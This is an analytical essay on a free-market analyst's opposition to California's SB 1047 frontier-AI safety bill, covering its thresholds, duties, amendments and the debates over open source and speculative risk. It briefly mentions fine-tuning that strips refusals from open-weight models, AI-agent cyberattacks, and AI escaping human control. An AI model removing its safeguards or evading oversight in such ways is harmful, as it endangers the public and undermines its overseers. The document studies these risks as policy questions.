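# James Czerniawski's opposition to California's SB 1047

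## James Czerniawski and what SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have made the developers of a few very expensive models plan for catastrophe before training them, test them before release, and answer to the state's attorney general if they failed to take reasonable care.

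James Czerniawski was then the senior technology policy analyst at Americans for Prosperity (AFP), a free-market advocacy group. He wrote a good deal in those years against new rules for AI but very little about SB 1047 itself, so it is easy to credit him with other people's arguments.

### Career and employers

According to the Consumer Choice Center (2025), Czerniawski took his first degree at Purchase College, part of the State University of New York, where he studied economics and early American history. He then took a master's in economics at George Mason University, where he held a fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute. Before AFP he worked at the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, which his later biographies omit. His speaker's biography for a 2024 conference, FreedomFest's *James Czerniawski* (2024), lists his subjects as antitrust,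 consumer privacy, cybersecurity, "technology and innovation issues" and Section 230 (the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post), but it does not mention AI by name.

On 1 July 2025 he moved to the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, as its head of emerging technology policy. The job description lists AI governance first.

Americans for Prosperity (AFP) and its sister organisation, the AFP Foundation, spend much of their effort on testimony, regulatory comments and lawsuits, so "think tank" is too narrow a term for AFP, which the FreedomFest biography describes as a national think tank with 35 state chapters. AFP's list of technology campaigns for 2023 and 2024 includes three on federal AI policy: a records request and then a lawsuit over President Biden's executive order on AI, a comment against a proposed Federal Communications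 Commission rule on AI in political advertising, and a comment against a Commerce Department rule that would have made AI developers report on advanced models and computing clusters. In May 2024 Czerniawski and a colleague, Scott Blackburn, sent the US Senate written testimony against federal legislation on AI in campaign material.

### His position before and during the bill's passage

Czerniawski's first substantial statement on AI regulation came in July 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a consumer protection inquiry. His opinion piece appeared in the New York Post on the weekend of 22–23 July, and Americans for Prosperity (AFP) published extracts in *Cracking Down on AI Companies Could Rob America of Economic Growth* (2023). He argued that the FTC was abusing its power to generate headlines against large technology companies. He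 also said it was straying into policing speech, because it was worried about false statements from a system built from articles, e-books and websites that people had written. Finally, he argued that the FTC was risking America's lead over China and a great deal of economic growth, citing a forecast that AI would add $7 trillion to world output over a decade.

The second complaint is weaker than it sounds. Czerniawski wrote that the FTC "regulates competition" and that "a speech regulator it is most certainly not", but the agency also enforces consumer protection law, which was the basis of the inquiry. The case is also awkward for opponents of AI legislation generally, because many of them say they prefer ex post enforcement (penalising harmful conduct after it occurs instead of requiring safeguards beforehand). Applying an existing statute to a product already on the market is close to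 that model. Czerniawski did write that agencies should enforce the law, but he objected to the FTC's motives and reach.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and AFP responded the same day with a statement from Czerniawski calling the order "the latest example of his administration's hostility toward emerging technology". Wiener's bill, SB 1047, adapted its computing thresholds from that order, according to Kohler (2024) in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a neutral account for the Carnegie Endowment.

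Czerniawski stated his views more fully in an undated newsletter for AFP supporters, which carries his name and AFP Foundation title. It most likely dates from the first half of 2024, some time after 26 January. In it, he referred to bills introduced "in 2024" and to the order of "October of last year", and reported that the AFP Foundation had sued for records about the order, a suit it announced on 26 January 2024. He also mentioned Murthy v. Missouri, a case about officials pressing social media companies to remove posts, but not the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2024. That omission is only weak evidence that the newsletter predates the ruling.

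Czerniawski began that newsletter (Americans for Prosperity, 2024) with ordinary uses of AI such as phone assistants, streaming recommendations and fitness watches, then warned that state legislators had introduced more than 600 AI bills that year. He thought some of them misunderstood the technology and others would stifle innovation and enlarge the bureaucracy. Most of the piece concerned the Biden order. He objected, partly on constitutional grounds, that the administration had bypassed Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for steering industry in emergencies, to regulate a new technology when there was no emergency. He also feared censorship. Officials had pressed for the removal of social media posts that people had already seen, he argued, but government control of AI might keep content from ever reaching the public. He closed by saying that continued American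 leadership depended on "not giving into the doomer vision of the technology and letting fear stymie progress".

"Doomer" is a hostile name for people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. Czerniawski did not mention SB 1047 in the newsletter, and the phrase is the closest he came to discussing the reasoning behind the bill. The newsletter's sharpest line, about billionaires "kept up at night by science fiction", is a quotation from Brian Chau, the director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future.

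### What he published on SB 1047

No article by Czerniawski devoted to SB 1047 has been found. For the months around the bill's passage, Americans for Prosperity lists only four works under his name: a podcast on government surveillance (11 July 2024), an article on free speech at the Supreme Court (8 August), a podcast on the Defense Production Act and AI (15 October) and a comment on AI in political advertising (1 November). Searches of the New York Post, Newsweek and the Washington Examiner also found none. He has written for The Hill and Newsmax too, so he may have published one there. His later articles for the Consumer Choice Center, from August 2025 to January 2026, cover topics including an Ohio AI bill, chatbots for children, data centres and surveillance law, but not SB 1047.

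Czerniawski's direct comment on SB 1047 is in a submission on a national AI action plan that he and Faith Burns, also of AFP, sent to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025, after the veto. An account of his opposition must also draw on the 2023 article, the October 2023 statement and the 2024 newsletter, which show his general views on AI regulation. Those views make it unlikely that he would have favoured SB 1047, but they don't establish his specific reasons for opposing it.

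### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The definition also included any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

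Computing gets cheaper, so a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in one year might cost half that a few years later, and the cost test would have put the cheaper model outside the law. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the computing thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature changed them. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

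The duties all turned on "critical harm", which had four forms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
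- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not count harm from the model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the danger.

### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and build the capability for a "full shutdown". It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of critical harm, how it would deal with later modifications of the model, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance, and the developer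 would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and let the attorney general see the full version on request.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

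Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and try to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

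Within 30 days of releasing a model, and then annually, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). From 1 January 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for telling the state their concerns about critical harm.

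SB 1047 would also have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the company would have had to record who the customer was and how they paid, ask whether they meant to train such a model, and be able to cut off the machines. The bill covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

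### Oversight, liability and CalCompute

The bill would have had the Government Operations Agency write regulations and guidance, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would choose the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

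The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. Although developers' duties began before training, the penalties applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek injunctions and damages, which the text did not limit to such cases. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, how closely it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

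SB 1047 also proposed spending public money on CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that would widen access to the computers AI research needs. The bill would only have set up a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, and even that depended on a later budget appropriation.

### Passage and the August amendments

The legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives 7 February 2024 as the date of introduction and shows ten amended versions before the final one. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The largest revision followed on 15 August, when Wiener accepted a package of changes as the bill cleared the Assembly's appropriations committee. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out the changes for the Center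 for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main ones were these:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members |
| Compliance filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement to the attorney general, with no new criminal liability |
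| Civil penalties | Available without harm | Only for actual harm or imminent danger |
| Fine-tuned models | Computing threshold alone | Computing threshold plus a fixed $10 million minimum |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |

Most of these changes eased the burden on developers, but a few added to it. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, whereas earlier they only had to send them to the new division. The rules for auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings faced penalties. Audits would also start in 2026 under the final text, rather than in 2028 as in the June draft.

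Wiener said that the amendments took account of concerns from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which had asked in July for the bill to move away from enforcement before any harm occurred. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought the changes were "more about optics than substance" and would do little to help universities and open-source developers. On the day the amendments went through, eight of California's Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill if it reached him.

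The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, though Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the count that day as 49 to 15. The Senate had to vote again because the Assembly had changed the text, and it approved the new version on 29 August by 30 votes to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, when it was on the whole stricter.

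## The objection that the bill would deter open-source developers and burden startups

Czerniawski defended open-source AI in a comment that he and Faith Burns wrote for Americans for Prosperity (2025) after the veto. They argued that open source spreads the technology, helps entrepreneurs and lets people learn quickly from each other's work, though they also saw a place for closed systems. They urged the White House to keep federal legislation from hindering open-source AI, and preferred enforcement after the fact against harmful uses, "agnostic on whether the tool is open or not". They added that restrictions on open source would hurt American competitiveness and invite a First Amendment challenge.

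That passage does not mention SB 1047. Elsewhere in the comment they objected to the bill because it would have created a "massive bureaucracy".

They offered little support for the open-source argument. They cited an estimate that open source has created more than $8 trillion of value, but that figure comes from a Harvard Business School paper on open-source software in general, not AI models. They gave the First Amendment point half a sentence and cited no case law. Their argument is presumably that publishing a model is a form of speech. SB 1047 might have faced that challenge, because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, before any harm had occurred. Whether a file of numerical weights counts as speech is unsettled.

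Czerniawski and Burns also warned that differing state rules for an all-purpose technology would create a "massive compliance cost regime" and stifle competition. They counted more than 800 state proposals by mid-March 2025, but proposals impose no compliance costs until they become law, and they did not estimate what any of them would cost. Their concern was the combined effect of many states' laws, so it applies to SB 1047 only as one of those laws.

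SB 1047 resembled their preferred model in some ways. The final version put the same duties on open and closed developers and reserved civil penalties for violations that caused harm or imminent danger. But it would also have gone beyond ex post enforcement by requiring developers to write protocols, run tests and hire auditors whether or not anything had gone wrong.

### How liability could keep models closed

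The 2024 debate was mostly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published that July, used Meta's free Llama models as its example. Meta trains Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy to remove the refusals, and research has shown that this is easy. If someone then used the copy in a major attack, California's attorney general might sue Meta. To avoid that risk, Meta's lawyers might advise it not to publish its next model.

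The damage would then spread to companies that had never trained a large model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that many small startups build on open models because they cannot afford to make their own. Without new open models, they would have to pay for access to closed ones or use older open ones. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made the same argument, and a contributor to Tech Policy Press warned that the United States would end up relying on a handful of firms for "paywalled AI technology".

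The fullest free-market statement of the objection is a June 2024 letter to Wiener and the legislature, available from the International Center for Law & Economics. Ten people from free-market and technology policy circles signed it, but neither Czerniawski nor anyone else from AFP did. The signatories argued that the bill's liability rules were incompatible with how people have built and shared open-source software for decades. They accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They also thought it could set back safety research, which often depends on open models.

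Some of the letter's objections concern provisions that were dropped from the final text: criminal liability, a new Frontier Model Division and the fees that would fund it. The signatories also wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. This overstated the bill's standard as of early August, "reasonable assurance", which under the draft did not mean full or practical certainty.

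### Which startups would have had duties

Startups had better reason to worry in May 2024 than they did by August. The version the Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model of similar performance, so smaller developers would have come within its scope as training methods improved. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) acknowledged good-faith concerns about smaller developers and said he was considering changes. After the bill reached the Assembly, he dropped the performance test and added the $100 million threshold.

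Wiener then responded more sharply to two of the bill's main critics in Silicon Valley, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he told them that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) likewise argued that the threshold would keep the bill from hampering innovation at smaller companies.

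Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August that even early-stage AI startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, and that several of its own companies had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the market price of the computing used to train one model, not to salaries, data or money raised from investors. Wiener's "not startups" was true of nearly all startups, but the bill had no exemption for young or small companies, so one that did spend that much on a single training run would have had the same duties as Google.

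Critics also feared that officials would use their power over the computing thresholds to extend the bill to more companies. As the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla complained in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill did not require the thresholds to be updated "as AI proves safe". This was partly right. The final text directed the Government Operations Agency to aim its annual updates at models posing significant risk and to consider the views of the open-source community, but did not require it to raise the thresholds if models proved harmless. But the agency had no power over the $100 million figure, so it could not have extended the bill to a startup that trained its own model for less.

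The signatories of the June letter also complained that the cost threshold would treat similar models differently. If one company trained a model for just over $100 million, they wrote, the state would regulate it in perpetuity, while a competitor could escape regulation by training a similar model six months later at lower prices. The final text kept this feature, which is odd for a safety law because a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than what it cost. But the feature would have helped latecomers, including startups, so it fits poorly with the claim that the bill would have shut them out.

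The signatories also predicted that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. He may well have been right about how courts would apply the law, but Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the draft did not specify this, and the final definition of a developer does not mention doing business in California either.

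### A worked example

Suppose that a firm spends $120 million on computing to train a model and then publishes the weights. One startup spends $2 million on computing to fine-tune the model, and another spends $12 million. Understanding AI put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in July 2024. At that price, the final text would have treated the three companies as follows:

| Company | Computing bought | Status | Duties |
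|---|---|---|---|
| Original firm, $120 million | About 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Developer of a covered model | All the developer's duties, with penalties of up to $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one |
| First startup, $2 million | About 2 × 10^24 operations | Not a developer | None |
| Second startup, $12 million | About 1.2 × 10^25 operations | Not a developer | None |

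The last row may be surprising, because short summaries of the bill tended to put the threshold for fine-tuning at $10 million. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, did so in a passage he described as deliberately simplified. The bill as passed also required at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $30 million at 2024 prices. The $10 million minimum that Wiener added in August would therefore have made no difference at first. It protected startups against later changes, such as a large fall in computing prices or a lower computing threshold set by the agency.

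The second startup's position could have changed in the same way. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $40 million, the startup's $12 million would have bought 3 × 10^25 operations, and it would have become a developer with the full set of duties. The first startup would have stayed exempt regardless of compute prices. Neither would have had to count what others had already spent fine-tuning the model, as Calvin explained in his overview of the August amendments.

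The original firm's responsibility for the two modified copies is less clear. It had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any "covered model derivative" caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Read literally, the definition counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so it would cover the $12 million copy but not the $2 million one, unless someone had combined the latter with other software. This looks like a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The omission probably would not have helped the firm much, because the firm was also responsible for harm that its original model materially enabled, and its protocol had to address the risks of later modifications, however little they cost.

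### What the original developer still risked

The objection about shutdowns was the easiest to resolve. Y Combinator had warned that a "kill switch" requirement could amount to a ban on open-source development, since developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener insisted that the duty had never covered such copies, and told Representative Zoe Lofgren the same in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The wording seems to have been less clear than he thought. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the draft limited the duty to copies under the developer's control for derivatives, but not for the covered model itself. The final text applied that limit to both.

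The standard of care also became more favourable to developers. On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development, compared the draft to asking a word processor's maker to give assurance that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. Under the reasonable care standard that Wiener adopted a week later, a developer that had investigated the risks properly but still misjudged them would have had a defence. Calvin added that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model without its help.

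Reasonable care is a familiar standard in other fields, but nobody had settled what it required of someone publishing an AI model. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who opposed the bill, said in July that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply. House Science Committee Democrats told the speaker of the Assembly that the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". A large company could pay lawyers and testers to deal with that uncertainty, but a startup that had just crossed the $100 million threshold would have found it harder, as Andreessen Horowitz argued.

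Wiener's other reply was that developers already faced liability. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause injury or property damage, so people could already sue the maker of any AI model, whatever its size. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. This is a weak answer, because most victims of an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer.

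But Wiener made the new liability sound narrower than it was. In July he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". At that point the bill allowed civil penalties without any harm, and even after the August amendments the harm did not have to amount to a catastrophe. The bill also imposed duties that ordinary negligence law does not, including the annual audit.

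After the August amendments, Brian Chau, whom Czerniawski had quoted in his newsletter, conceded in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* (From the New World) that the bill had improved, above all on criminal liability. He still thought it punished AI research instead of bad actors, with fines large enough to "bankrupt any individual or small company". The fines could not have bankrupted most individuals or small companies, because they applied only to developers of covered models and were capped at a share of the training cost. But the attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap.

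Chau's broader complaint is stronger, because the original developer could still have been liable for harm involving copies it no longer controlled. According to the copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), any contract term that shifted liability to users in exchange for access would have been void, so the developer could not have used a licence to pass that liability on to people who downloaded its model. While Newsom was considering a veto, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, said its concerns about open source had not changed since May.

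### Would developers have stopped releasing models?

The bill added work and some legal uncertainty for a developer whose tests found no dangerous capability, but it did not prevent an open release. A model that could materially help someone build a biological weapon was a harder case. Wiener answered in May that the developer of such a model would have to install reasonable safeguards. That works for a closed model, where the developer controls every copy, but users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The developer might therefore have had no lawful way to release the weights without getting rid of the capability itself. The critics were right on this point, although supporters such as Mowshowitz thought the law ought to stop such a release.

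Cyberattacks are less clear-cut. Understanding AI noted that a model useful to attackers might be even more useful to defenders, and asked whether a court would consider this. Negligence law does generally weigh an activity's benefits against its risks, so the change to reasonable care made this defence more plausible, though a cautious company might not want to be the first to try it.

Startups would have kept access to the open models already available. Meta's largest model in July 2024, Llama 3.1, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Startups could have lost access to later, more expensive models, and how much that mattered depended on the cost of training. If developers learned to build leading models for under $100 million, the bill would hardly affect open releases. If the cost rose above that, but not so high that Meta would stop publishing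 its models anyway, Understanding AI expected the market to split between powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. Bengio's point about the $100 million threshold does not address this concern, because a startup with no duties under the bill could still lose the model it depended on.

Startups that rented closed models had a similar but smaller worry. Andreessen Horowitz warned that they could suddenly lose access if the attorney general had a model shut down. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, but a court could still have issued an injunction against the developer.

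## The objection that catastrophic risk from AI was speculative

Whether SB 1047 was worth its drawbacks depended on the likelihood of the disasters it was meant to prevent. Czerniawski gave no estimate of this in his published statements. In his 2024 newsletter for Americans for Prosperity, he warned against the "doomer vision" and against letting fear hold back progress. The only passage there that treats the danger as unreal is the quotation from Brian Chau about billionaires and science fiction. Czerniawski presumably agreed with it, since he quoted it approvingly to show the harm bad AI policy could do. But the rest of the quotation is about "extremists" taking control of personal technology, not about whether AI could cause a disaster.

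In their March 2025 comment for Americans for Prosperity, Czerniawski and Faith Burns wrote that state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear of the technology". They had just criticised SB 1047, Colorado's AI law on discrimination by automated systems, and the many proposals then before state legislatures. The phrase therefore applies to SB 1047 but does not address the particular dangers the bill was about. It also describes legislators' motives, and legislators who act out of fear may still be right about the dangers. Burns and Czerniawski did not say which dangers legislators had exaggerated.

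Burns and Czerniawski contrasted this fear with the 1990s, when the Clinton administration left the internet and online commerce alone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made the same comparison in more detail, crediting the success of American internet policy to Congress not trying to solve "every hypothetical concern about the internet" in advance. This is a good argument for patience when early mistakes are easy to correct, but a weaker one if the technology might help someone kill thousands of people, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Burns and Czerniawski also praised the 1990s approach for sparing innovators the "sign off" of an unelected official, but SB 1047 would not have required official permission to train or release a model.

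In the same comment, Burns and Czerniawski attack the "precautionary principle", which they describe as a fixation on worst cases that discounts the benefits of experimenting, but they were writing about energy permits and supply chains. Other critics applied the phrase to SB 1047 in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which used it to describe the "limited duty exemption" in an earlier version of the bill. The phrase only partly fits the final bill, because a developer would not have had to prove a model safe before releasing it.

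### The August 2024 veto letter

Eight organisations made a fuller version of the argument in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. The signatories included the R Street Institute, TechFreedom, the Bay Area Council and NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, but not AFP.

The signatories accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but thought it was still basically flawed because "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They called the harms from misuse "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to cause mass casualties, but described the damage to California's economy as "all too real". They expected heavy compliance costs and uncertainty about which models the law covered. For example, the $100 million threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing,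 which they thought would be difficult or impossible to work out because large customers negotiate their own terms. They also said that some of the bill's requirements went further than the European Union's AI Act, and that CalCompute, the part of the bill they liked, had shrunk to a feasibility study.

The signatories were right that no such mass-casualty event had happened, but the bill also covered very costly cyberattacks that killed nobody, which the letter did not discuss. They also exaggerated the contrast between theoretical harms and real costs. Developers would certainly have had some compliance costs, but the signatories put no figure on them, and their claim that the bill would chill investment was also a forecast about a law not yet in force. The pricing problem would have mattered only for models that cost close to $100 million.

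As evidence about future risk, the signatories cited research concluding that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". This does little for their case, because an attacker could benefit from what a model already knows, and the bill's threshold for harm was far below an existential threat.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

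A harm can be speculative because it has never happened, because nobody knows how probable it is, or because it is improbable. The critics tended to conflate these reasons, though they lead to different conclusions.

The veto letter relied mainly on the fact that the harm had never happened. A commenter on *In Support of SB 1047*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, made the same point by comparing the bill to regulating the first car manufacturers before anyone had died in an accident. But lawmakers could learn from early car accidents because each killed only a few people, while the first critical harm from AI might be a mass killing. The bill was also aimed at models more powerful than any then known to exist, and the safety record of weaker models is poor evidence of how safe more powerful ones would be.

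Bengio argued that waiting to act was especially dangerous with open models. In an opinion piece that Wiener's office helped arrange, he pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could recall the model once it had been released. With much more capable models on the way, he wrote, "we cannot wait for their open release before acting". His example was not a catastrophe, but it shows why a rule made after the event may come too late.

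Supporters of the bill conceded that the probability of catastrophe was unknown. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues answered investors who had called the bill's scenarios science fiction in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024). They wrote that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain, but that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing, and that some could emerge within years. They gave no figures and based their judgement on their own expertise.

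House Science Committee Democrats drew the opposite conclusion from similar uncertainty. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and thought the bill premature. Burns and Czerniawski similarly thought policymakers should understand a technology before they write rules for it, and proposed a moratorium to give Congress and federal regulators a "learning period". But uncertainty about the size of a risk is a good reason to learn more about it, and SB 1047's tests, audits and incident reports would have helped with that. The uncertainty is a better argument against the bill's liability provisions, which would have judged developers partly by the quality of their testing before anyone had agreed on what good testing was.

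A very low probability of harm would have been the best reason to reject the bill, but only if it was low relative to the cost of reducing it. Suppose that compliance had cost all the covered developers together $10 million a year, leaving aside any models they delayed or abandoned. The law would have paid for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $500 million disaster by two percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by a hundredth of a percentage point. The $10 million is only an assumption, and critics would say that the abandoned models are the main cost. Neither side offered the numbers needed to judge whether a disaster was too unlikely to justify the precautions.

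Bengio and colleagues added that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for them. Aaronson, who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, agreed that someone who finds the idea of serious harm ridiculous has no reason to object to liability that matters only if the harm occurs. Another commenter on his blog, Neil, pointed out that developers would have to write safety plans whether or not anything went wrong. He also expected them to copy each other's plans, because following common practice would be the best defence in court, and so to repeat each other's mistakes. The final text gave this worry some support by directing courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies.

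Czerniawski's word "doomer" poorly describes the case for the bill. Aaronson thought that a true doomer, who believed AI would rapidly improve itself and escape control, might find SB 1047 "basically irrelevant". He expected the bill to help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond. Not every opponent dismissed the risk. A LawAI commentary complained that some writers, including Dean Ball on SB 1047, accepted that AI could soon cause large-scale disasters but still opposed the bills meant to prevent them. Newsom also spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" on the day he vetoed the bill (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024).

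### Punishing misuse instead of regulating development

The veto letter proposed instead to hold "bad actors directly responsible", as several other California bills then aimed to do. ALEC Action, another free-market group, also wanted narrow laws against concrete harms, such as the sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift. Burns and Czerniawski wrote that existing laws often apply to AI.

Punishing people who misuse AI works well for deepfakes, because there is usually a culprit to prosecute, the threat of punishment may deter others, and the damage from any one case is limited. It works much less well for the harms SB 1047 covers. Killing people with a biological weapon is already among the most serious crimes, so another law against it would add little deterrence. The attacker might be dead or in a hostile country, and could not compensate thousands of victims. If a model caused the harm while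 acting with little human oversight, there might be no misuser to punish.

The critics argued more convincingly that developers cannot control everything their customers do. The veto letter quoted the eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to do so "completely". Reasonable care would not have required complete control, but it would have required developers to take precautions against other people's crimes, and people can reasonably disagree about how far that duty should go.

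Recent cyberattacks show the limits of relying on prosecution. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025, in Fortune). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. California's attorney general could do little about such a group, but the developer could cut off its access. In another case, AI agents did nearly all of the work for criminals who collected login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports a similar intervention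 in September 2026.

These cases support giving developers some responsibility for misuse, but they don't prove that SB 1047 was necessary, since Anthropic acted without it. A developer could not have cut off access if the attackers had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Evidence from 2026

Evidence about the kinds of danger the bill described was much better by late 2026, but none of the findings below involved a critical harm as the bill defined it.

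The sceptics' best evidence is a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group 4 of 77 did so (5.2 percent), against 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

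Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a much larger effect. When surveyed, they predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. This counts in the sceptics' favour, because it shows that informed people can overestimate how much a model's knowledge helps in a laboratory.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group got further through the procedures, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about trained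 biologists or the models of late 2026.

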